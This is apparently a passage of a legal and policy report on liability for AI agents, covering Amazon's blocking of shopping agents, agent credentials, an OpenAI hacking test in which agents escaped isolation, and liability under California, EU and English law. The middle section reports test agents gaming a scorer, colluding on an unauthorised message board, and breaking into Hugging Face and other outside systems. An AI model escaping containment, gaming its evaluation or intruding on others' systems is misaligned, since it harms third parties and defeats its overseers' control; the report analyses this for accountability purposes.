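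Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

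### How a site can tell an agent from a person

The simplest method is to read the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or other program when it requests a page. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. It had an obvious reason to decline, because a website can refuse an agent that identifies itself. Modern Retail (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information from websites.

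If an agent doesn't identify itself, a site has to guess whether a visitor is a person or software. It can look for clicks that come too quickly or regularly, connections from data centres, or technical traces of automation. It can also set a puzzle that people find easier than software does. These methods work less well against Comet, which runs on the customer's own computer and connects from the customer's home. They can also flag people by mistake, such as someone whose screen reader moves through a page in an unusual way.

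A user-agent string is easy to fake, so proposals for agent identifiers generally rely on cryptographic signatures. The builder signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a published one. An impostor can copy Comet's name but not its signature. A fuller credential would also describe the customer's permission:

| Question | What the credential would contain | What Amazon could do with it |
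|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The builder and product, with the builder's signature | Admit Comet and block imitations or a faulty version |
| For whom is it acting? | A link to one customer's account | Distinguish her agent from a thief with her password |
| With what authority? | Limits, such as pet food up to $60 | Reject an order above the limit |
| Who can revoke it? | An expiry date and a way for the customer to cancel | Stop the agent without closing the account |

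Parts of this already exist. OAuth, a standard that many websites use, lets a person give an application limited access to an account and withdraw it later, without sharing a password. But the website has to offer it, and Amazon has little reason to do so for a rival's shopping agent. An identifier also would not stop an agent from pretending to be a person, or prove who the human customer is. If every site received the same credential for a customer, it would be easier to track her across sites, so each site should probably receive a different one.

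### Certified delegation

Perplexity therefore has little reason to identify its agent while Amazon can refuse any agent that identifies itself. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that agents get access in exchange for meeting a safety standard. A website could not refuse an agent that meets the standard merely because it is automated, but could still refuse one that fails it.

They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent act as her representative, using only the privileges she already has. She can withdraw this authority at any time. To be certified, the agent must have explicit authorisation, keep records that others can check, respect limits on how often it contacts the site, and collect no more data than it needs.

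The economic argument is about investment by a user, a builder and a platform. Each spends money before they can settle all the details, and they bargain over the gains afterwards. They divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

An invented example shows how giving Amazon a veto could stop Perplexity from building a good shopping agent. Suppose the agent would produce gains of $120 million, but Perplexity must first spend $45 million adapting it to Amazon. Amazon, Perplexity and customers each receive the average amount they add to the gains across all the orders in which the three could join. If Amazon has a veto, there are no gains unless all three agree, so each receives $40 million. Perplexity would lose $5 million, so it does not build the agent. Now suppose customers have a right to use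 the agent, and they and Perplexity could achieve gains of $90 million without Amazon's cooperation. Amazon adds $30 million if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to $10 million, while customers and Perplexity receive $55 million each. Perplexity's share now exceeds what it must spend, so it builds the agent.

But suppose the agent also causes $20 million of harm to other shoppers and sellers, and $5 million of safety work would prevent that harm. Perplexity bears none of the harm, so it skips the work unless its access depends on doing it.

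| Who controls access | Perplexity's profit | Harm to others | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None, as it does not build | None | None |
| The customer | $10 million | $20 million | $55 million |
| Certification | $5 million | None | $70 million |

The result depends on the figures. Amazon's veto would do less damage if Amazon could commit in advance to a larger share for Perplexity, and the agent would not be built if a certificate cost $15 million. Somebody must also write the standard and check agents against it, and both Amazon and the largest builders would want to influence that work. Zhang and Xu present their own simulations only as illustrations, and accept that platform control can be better where privacy or risks to others matter most.

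Their conditions exclude agents that override access controls, so Comet would not have qualified in August 2025 if Amazon is right that it evaded a barrier. But under the same conditions, Amazon could not have turned away a compliant version of Comet just for being an agent.

### Who pays for ten cases of cat food?

Suppose a customer asks Comet to reorder one case of cat food for at most $60. Comet instead orders ten cases for $600, and the seller does not accept food returns. Today Amazon would see an ordinary order from a logged-in customer. Nearly every American state has adopted a law that lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions, so the customer probably owes the money. She could try to recover the extra $540 from Perplexity. If its terms capped liability at a year's fees and she paid $20 a month, she would get at most $240. Amazon might refund her to keep her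 business, but it would then be paying for another company's mistake.

Zhang and Xu divide the work of making delegation safe among the three parties. The account holder specifies what she wants and monitors the agent, the builder makes the agent reliable and controls its authority, and the platform handles authentication, payment security and fraud. They describe these tasks as investments, but the same division could also be used to assign losses, with each party paying for failures in its own part.

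Under that rule, Perplexity would pay if the agent misread one case as ten. The customer would pay if she told it to "stock up" without setting a limit. If the agent presented a credential with a $60 limit and Amazon accepted a $600 order anyway, Amazon should bear at least part of the loss.

The rule works less well if the seller's listing was misleading. The customer's instruction was clear and Amazon's payment system worked, but the agent took "pack of ten" to mean ten tins when it meant ten cases. The seller is the obvious party to blame but may be hard to reach. Perplexity could still have prevented the loss by having its software check the total against the customer's limit before paying, which doesn't require understanding the listing. Perplexity would also hold most of the evidence of what the agent saw and did. Making the builder pay unless its records show that someone else was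 at fault would give Perplexity a reason to add the check and keep the records.

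## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and California sues

In the disputes over PocketOS and Comet, a customer had set the agent to work, so the companies behind it could point to that customer's instructions or permissions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI itself was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI had instructed them. In November, California sued the company over this attack and similar incidents.

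### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

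METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

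The newspaper reports that the attack lasted six days, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives roughly two and a half. The shorter figure fits the period when agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems, from 11 to 13 July, and the longer one probably includes the days they spent looking for a way in.

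OpenAI's longer technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

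The agents did all this to try to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to work out the flags without the hacking the tasks called for. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. Greenblatt found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact check how an agent had obtained its flag, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

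Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company could not identify the model responsible. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day. Even with its own security team and a full log, Hugging Face, a technology company, could not identify the provider until OpenAI came forward.

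### One company in every role

OpenAI was the provider, builder and deployer of the agents. It trained the models, built the software around them, chose the tasks and decided what the agents were allowed to reach. This makes the case an unusually clear test of a provider's accountability, because most of the usual defenses are unavailable. OpenAI ran the computers and kept the agents' written reasoning, so it can't argue that it saw only fragments of the work through an API. Nor can it blame a customer for giving the agents too much access. No liability cap protects OpenAI, because Hugging Face had not agreed to any contract covering the test.

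Hugging Face wrote in July that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model. The remark was accurate, but for a different reason. Usage policies bind customers, and no customer was involved, so identity checks on customers would not have helped either.

Some Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and the platform's software had flaws. Both contributed to the attack. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a California court could reduce its damages in proportion to its share of the fault. But a flaw that nobody had found before is weak evidence of carelessness, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect hundreds of agents from a company it was not dealing with.

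### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If an OpenAI employee had done the same things on purpose, prosecutors would have a fairly simple case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly be committing a crime. The main statute is the CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, and it requires the unauthorised access to be intentional. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI told its models to hack, but meant them to target the test software.

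The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity helps with only half of this problem. If the user of an AI tool is the one who accesses a website, then OpenAI, which was using the agents, accessed Hugging Face, but it did not do so intentionally. Some parts of the CFAA cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly or even by accident, but they still require the access itself to be intentional.

During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." That would be excellent evidence against a human hacker, but it probably doesn't supply the missing intent here, because a court can't convict an agent and a company's state of mind normally comes from the people who act for it. OpenAI says its staff uncovered this activity only after 19 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was over.

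Prosecutors would not find it easier to charge OpenAI with helping to commit a crime. Just Security, an online law journal, explains that the charge requires deliberate participation in the wrongdoing, not just knowledge of it. Prosecutors could argue that managers were sure the agents would break into somebody's systems and ran the test anyway, but ignoring a warning falls well short of that.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, also ask whether Anthropic could be liable, having disclosed that its models entered the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The act expressly bars civil claims under it for negligently designed software, which is close to what a critic of either company would want to allege.

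Britain may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the country's computer misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online. Such an offence would fit these facts better than a hacking offence does. Parliament would have to draft it narrowly, because security researchers also release tools that can do harm if misused.

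### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the problem of intent by bringing a civil suit. Iowa Attorney General (2026) describes an earlier letter in which fifteen states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. Bonta's complaint, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

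Bonta relies first on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. To show that the testing was unfair, the state would probably have to persuade the judge that the harm it did to the public outweighed its usefulness.

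Bonta also alleges a public nuisance, a claim that governments have long used against blocked roads and polluted rivers. The state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. A break-in at one private company looks less like a public nuisance than lead paint in thousands of houses, but Bonta argues that the tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information.

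Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that he also alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which would leave at least 53 that the public did not know about. The incidents could vary widely in seriousness, since an agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that stole a company's credentials might both count as a loss of control. Bonta says he cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

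California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, return any money or property it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the judge counts as one violation. The last row of this table uses an invented number of people.

| One violation is | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
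|---|---|---|
| One loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| One agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| One Californian who saw a misleading safety claim | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Judges have a lot of discretion here. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted each misleading communication separately. OpenAI's statements about safety could therefore cost it far more than the hacking. None of the penalty would go to Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its servers.

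Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits used the same law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property through the practice they challenge.

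### Was the attack foreseeable?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A negligence claim by Hugging Face would also depend heavily on this. Several things had happened before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July:

- On 11 May, researchers from several universities and companies, including OpenAI, published the ExploitGym paper. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags in their tests, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one.
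- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and closed the weaknesses it had found.
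- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

The blog post presents the paper as proof that OpenAI had been warned. That seems too strong, because an agent that uses the wrong flaw in the test software has cheated but has not left the test. The events of late June and early July are much better evidence. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not realise at the time how significant the message board was, and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

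Negligence requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, as Singapore's IMDA group noted. By 7 July OpenAI had evidence that agents under test could seize control of a service and get online without permission, so harm to somebody else's computers was a foreseeable result of continuing the tests. Calling the attack "entirely" foreseeable is still an overstatement, because nobody could reasonably have predicted that 700 agents would divide up the work of attacking one company.

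Negligence also depends on what precautions were available. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This may reassure paying customers, but it also shows that OpenAI already had a relevant precaution. OpenAI had a good reason not to let the guardrails block hacking during a test of hacking ability, but less reason not to have them silently alert a person, which would not have affected the scores.

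Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI noticed nearly a week after the attack had ended.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the suit in a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company said it had published a detailed technical report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It promised to keep working with Bonta's office, but said the suit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab."

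OpenAI has a point about the other labs, though it would be a weak defence to negligence. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems, and Johnson reports that METR told Congress many leading companies mainly use other AI systems or written instructions to control models under test. But American courts have accepted since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

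A better argument for OpenAI is that if publishing leads to penalties, other companies may publish or test less. OpenAI runs such tests to find dangerous abilities before customers get them, and much of the evidence against it comes from its own report. But a company that pays nothing when its tests go wrong has too little reason to contain them, because other people bear the losses. And if California proves that OpenAI kept 53 incidents from the public, the company will find it hard to claim it was punished for candour. A legal duty to report incidents would ease the conflict between penalties and openness, because companies could not avoid a lawsuit by keeping quiet.

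OpenAI's statement also gives the outside investigation too much weight. The company said it "commissioned and published" an independent report. Greenblatt writes that the investigators took no payment, and that their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is the main thing California disputes.

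In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it involved "dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Nobody sent the agents to Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI chose the model, removed the safeguards and restarted the tests. The civil case is about those decisions. A California law, AB 316, also limits a defendant's ability to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

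### When a public body runs the test

Responsibility is harder to assign when the provider and the deployer are different organisations, even if both are trying to make AI safer. Suppose a government institute tests how well a company's model can hack. The company switches off the model's safeguards at the institute's request, and the institute leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent then adds malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and the volunteer who maintains the project spends a week finding and removing it.

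In this example, the company is the provider and the institute is the deployer. The institute could have prevented this incident by cutting off internet access, though that would have made the test less realistic. Its position resembles that of Railway and PocketOS, which controlled the relevant access in their case.

The company can do more to prevent the same thing from happening to the next deployer, because it can try to train the model to leave outsiders alone even with the safeguards off. It may also know more about how the model behaves without them. If it had seen the model attack outsiders in its own tests and did not warn the institute, it should bear a good part of the blame. OpenAI had both kinds of control in July and could have used either.

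The maintainer would struggle to recover anything from either of them. In Britain, the intent problem would be much the same as under the CFAA, and English negligence law generally gives no damages for wasted time and annoyance alone.

People who had installed the software would have a better claim if the malicious code damaged their computers. They could argue that the institute should never have connected the test to the internet. Their claim against the company would be weaker if the institute knew what it was getting when it asked for a model without safeguards.

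## Laws that bar the defence that the AI did it

OpenAI had no customer to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but a company in its position could still try to blame the agents. Air Canada tried this with a chatbot that had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt $812. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California's senators, there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this kind of argument.

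California has banned the defence that the AI did it. The European Union and a group of English lawyers reach a similar result in other ways, but what a victim can recover varies greatly between the three.

Suppose a woman pays a builder $15 a month for an agent that tidies her laptop. She asks it to free up some space, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs and a folder that her brother's joinery company shares with her so that she can proofread its bids. The folder's deletion spreads to the company's computers, and the company misses a deadline and loses a contract that would have earned it $80,000. A data recovery firm charges the woman $1,800 and recovers about half the photographs. She is the deployer, and neither she nor the company has a contract with the provider of the agent's model.

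### California: one excuse fewer

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges. This covers the provider and the builder. It also covers the woman, because the law has no exception for consumers, so she could not use this defence if her brother's company sued her. A company like Railway, which only received an agent's command, has probably not developed, modified or used the AI.

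The ban matters mainly for causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because an independent event, such as a stranger's crime, came between the carelessness and the harm. Without the ban, a builder might argue that its agent's decision was such an event. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian must still prove that the company was careless and that this led to the injury, but the company can't call the software's decision an independent cause. The company can still argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, which may reduce what the company owes.

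TechNet, a group representing technology executives, warned that the bill would create strict liability. It and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators addressed the second concern in September 2025 by adding that defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault. The builder could therefore argue that the woman gave the agent access to her whole disk, that the joinery company kept no other copy of its bid, or that the model was to blame. It could presumably also rely on a liability cap in its contract with her.

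The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) points out that the bill removes a defence that was unlikely to succeed and does not change the basis for liability. The complaint about strict liability was therefore wrong. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail". But the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told senators that it was a small step and would not make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

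Defendants can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. This makes the law a small step, because a competent lawyer will turn the first argument into the second. The Assembly's analysis describes unforeseeability as an argument the bill seeks to bar, but the amended text protects evidence about it, and courts will probably follow the text. The foreseeability defence won't help the builder much, since deleting the wrong files is the most obvious risk of an agent that deletes files. But the defence is strongest when an agent does something truly strange, which is also when blaming the agent is most tempting.

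The case for passing the law early was still reasonable. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, complained that courts took 25 years to apply the product liability rules for ordinary shops to Amazon's marketplace. AB 316 settles one question, whether defendants can argue that the AI did it, before anyone has to spend years litigating it.

It doesn't help the joinery company, though, because courts are still reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused for this reason to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income. The company could argue that deleting its bid damaged its property, but it is uncertain whether that argument works for a digital file.

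### The European Union: strict liability for software

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives victims a claim instead of barring a defence. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable, and it counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so it covers an agent sold by subscription. It does not count information as a product. A chatbot that gives bad instructions for clearing a disk may only have supplied information, whereas an agent that clears the disk has done the damage itself.

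The builder is the manufacturer of the tidying agent. The directive also applies to makers of components, including intangible ones, so the provider is liable too if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The woman could then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. A company that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but one that only uses somebody else's agent does not.

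A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it (including when they aren't concentrating), what other products it will connect to, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A warning that the agent may delete files would not make an unsafe agent safe. The closest thing to AB 316 is in the recitals, a preamble that guides judges but does not create rules by itself. It explains that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

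However, unexpected behaviour is not automatically a defect. The builder could argue that everyone knows agents sometimes make mistakes. A court might reasonably answer that people expect an agent that tidies files to move them to a recycle bin before destroying them. Railway now has a similar safeguard, holding deleted disks for 48 hours.

The woman would normally struggle to prove a defect because the builder has the records. The directive helps her in several ways:

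- Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the builder to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the builder does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned, broke a mandatory safety rule or lacked logs that the law requires.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

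The builder can contest each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may withdraw this defence for some kinds of product. This defence would be hard to use here, because agents were deleting the wrong data well before this accident. A manufacturer that can still update a product counts as in control of it, so the builder can't avoid liability on the ground that a later update introduced the defect.

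The directive's biggest limits are on the kinds of loss it covers. These are death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The woman can therefore recover the $1,800. She may get little for the permanently lost photographs, since they had almost no market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. If she had kept a free backup, she might have no loss to claim. Oddly, the directive covers objects used both at home and for work, such as a laptop, but not files used for both.

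The directive compensates only human beings and does not treat purely financial loss as damage, so the joinery company gets nothing under it and PocketOS would have got nothing either. The woman who lost her job over the wholesaler's email would also have got nothing, unless the experience made her ill. They would have to rely on contract or national negligence law. For losses that the directive does cover, neither a contract nor a national law may cap what the manufacturer owes, so the twelve-month caps that left PocketOS with so little would not bind the woman with the photographs.

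Many agents will fall outside these rules at first, because the directive applies only to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An agent on sale since 2025 stays under the old rules until a substantial modification makes it a new product. Replacing its model with a much more capable one might qualify. But unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change does not count if the manufacturer foresaw it in the original risk assessment. This gives builders that replace models every few months an incentive to include those replacements in the assessment.

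### England: foreseeability without a statute

English law has no equivalent of AB 316, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it does not need one. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. The taskforce's July statement is not binding, but according to Burges Salmon, courts and lawyers have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and judges will probably take this one seriously too.

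The taskforce bases responsibility on what people and companies did with an AI system. Pinsent Masons quotes its central conclusion that a developer or deployer, or both, are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This is close to the position under California's amended statute. Liability also depends on the system's limitations and on how closely someone should have supervised it.

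The builder of the tidying agent would probably be liable under this test. The provider's position is less clear, because the taskforce is more lenient towards developers of general-purpose models. But a provider that advertises its model for running agents with access to files would struggle to argue that deleting the wrong files was an unforeseeable kind of act.

The taskforce treats deliberate misuse differently. If a criminal had told the agent to destroy the files, the developer would probably not be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable.

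Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That can be impossible to answer if nobody can tell whether the model or the builder's software caused the deletion. Burges Salmon reports that, under the final statement, a court may also ask whether each company materially contributed to the damage. The woman's own mistakes could reduce her compensation but not eliminate it, for example if she saw the first wrong deletion and let the agent carry on.

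Organisations that deploy agents are less able to shift the blame. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning the organisation stays responsible whoever does the work. A hospital trust, for example, can't escape its duty to a patient by blaming a defect in a developer's AI tool. An employer can also be liable when an employee uses AI carelessly. Professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

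Product liability is still the weak point, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only inside a physical product. The act could help a child injured by a robot lawnmower, but not the woman who lost her photographs, even if both systems ran the same model. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the act. For now, she would probably do best under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which gives consumers a remedy if digital content they bought damages their other files and reasonable care would have prevented the damage.

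The table shows who could sue whom over the accident. The Californian claims come from the state's general law, because AB 316 does not create any.

| Claim | California | EU directive | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against builder | Yes, in contract or negligence; a cap may apply | Yes, without proving carelessness; no cap | Yes, in contract or negligence |
| Woman against provider | Possible in negligence, but harder | Yes, if the model was defective | Possible if this kind of harm was foreseeable |
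| Joinery company against builder | Probably fails, as the loss is purely financial | No | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Joinery company against provider | Probably fails | No | Probably fails |
| Joinery company against woman | Probably fails, though she can't blame the agent | No, as she is not a manufacturer | Probably fails |

In all three places, the victim with the $80,000 loss is worse off than the one with the $1,800 bill. Barring the excuse that the AI did it makes no difference to that, because the company's problem is the type of loss it suffered. (Proposals for new liability rules and compulsory insurance could change this, but legislators have not adopted them.)

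### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives individuals no right to sue. The Act can still help them indirectly, because the product liability directive presumes a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule.

The Act confusingly uses "provider" for two different businesses. The table matches the Act's roles to the terms used here and shows who would have held each role if the Act had applied to PocketOS.

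| Role in the Act | Term used here | PocketOS case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provider | Anthropic | Inform builders about the model; for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Provider of an AI system | Builder | Cursor's maker | For high-risk systems, manage risks and ensure accuracy, robustness and human oversight |
| Deployer | Deployer | PocketOS | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions and supervise use |
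| None | Host or toolmaker | Railway | None under the Act for this role |

One company can hold several roles under the Act, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude Code. The woman with the laptop has no role, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use.

Most of the duties on builders and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that tidies files on a laptop or writes code would not normally qualify, but many agents have no single intended use. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer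 would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible. In one study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. So for about a year after the product liability directive starts to apply, victims will not be able to use a breach of these duties, such as a failure to keep logs, to raise a presumption that an agent was defective.

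*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's division of roles works poorly for agents because it relies on companies being able to assess a system's risks before selling it. An agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later. Cursor's maker could not have known that a PocketOS file contained a key to the production database. The measures the Act requires also suit agents poorly. Builders of high-risk systems must declare how accurate their systems are, which makes sense for software that recognises images. It is harder to say what accuracy means for an agent like the one that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

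Under the amended Act, a customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes over the builder's duties. The original builder must then help by sharing technical documents and known failures and by providing access for testing. But the builder is exempt from this duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, and many builders will presumably add that to their terms.

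The Act's most serious omission is that it often gives no role to the businesses whose tools an agent uses, and relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. Railway, which was probably best placed to prevent the PocketOS loss, is one of these businesses. Enforcement is also understaffed. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, while METR employed 30 mostly to study the risks of agents.

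### When one agent hires another

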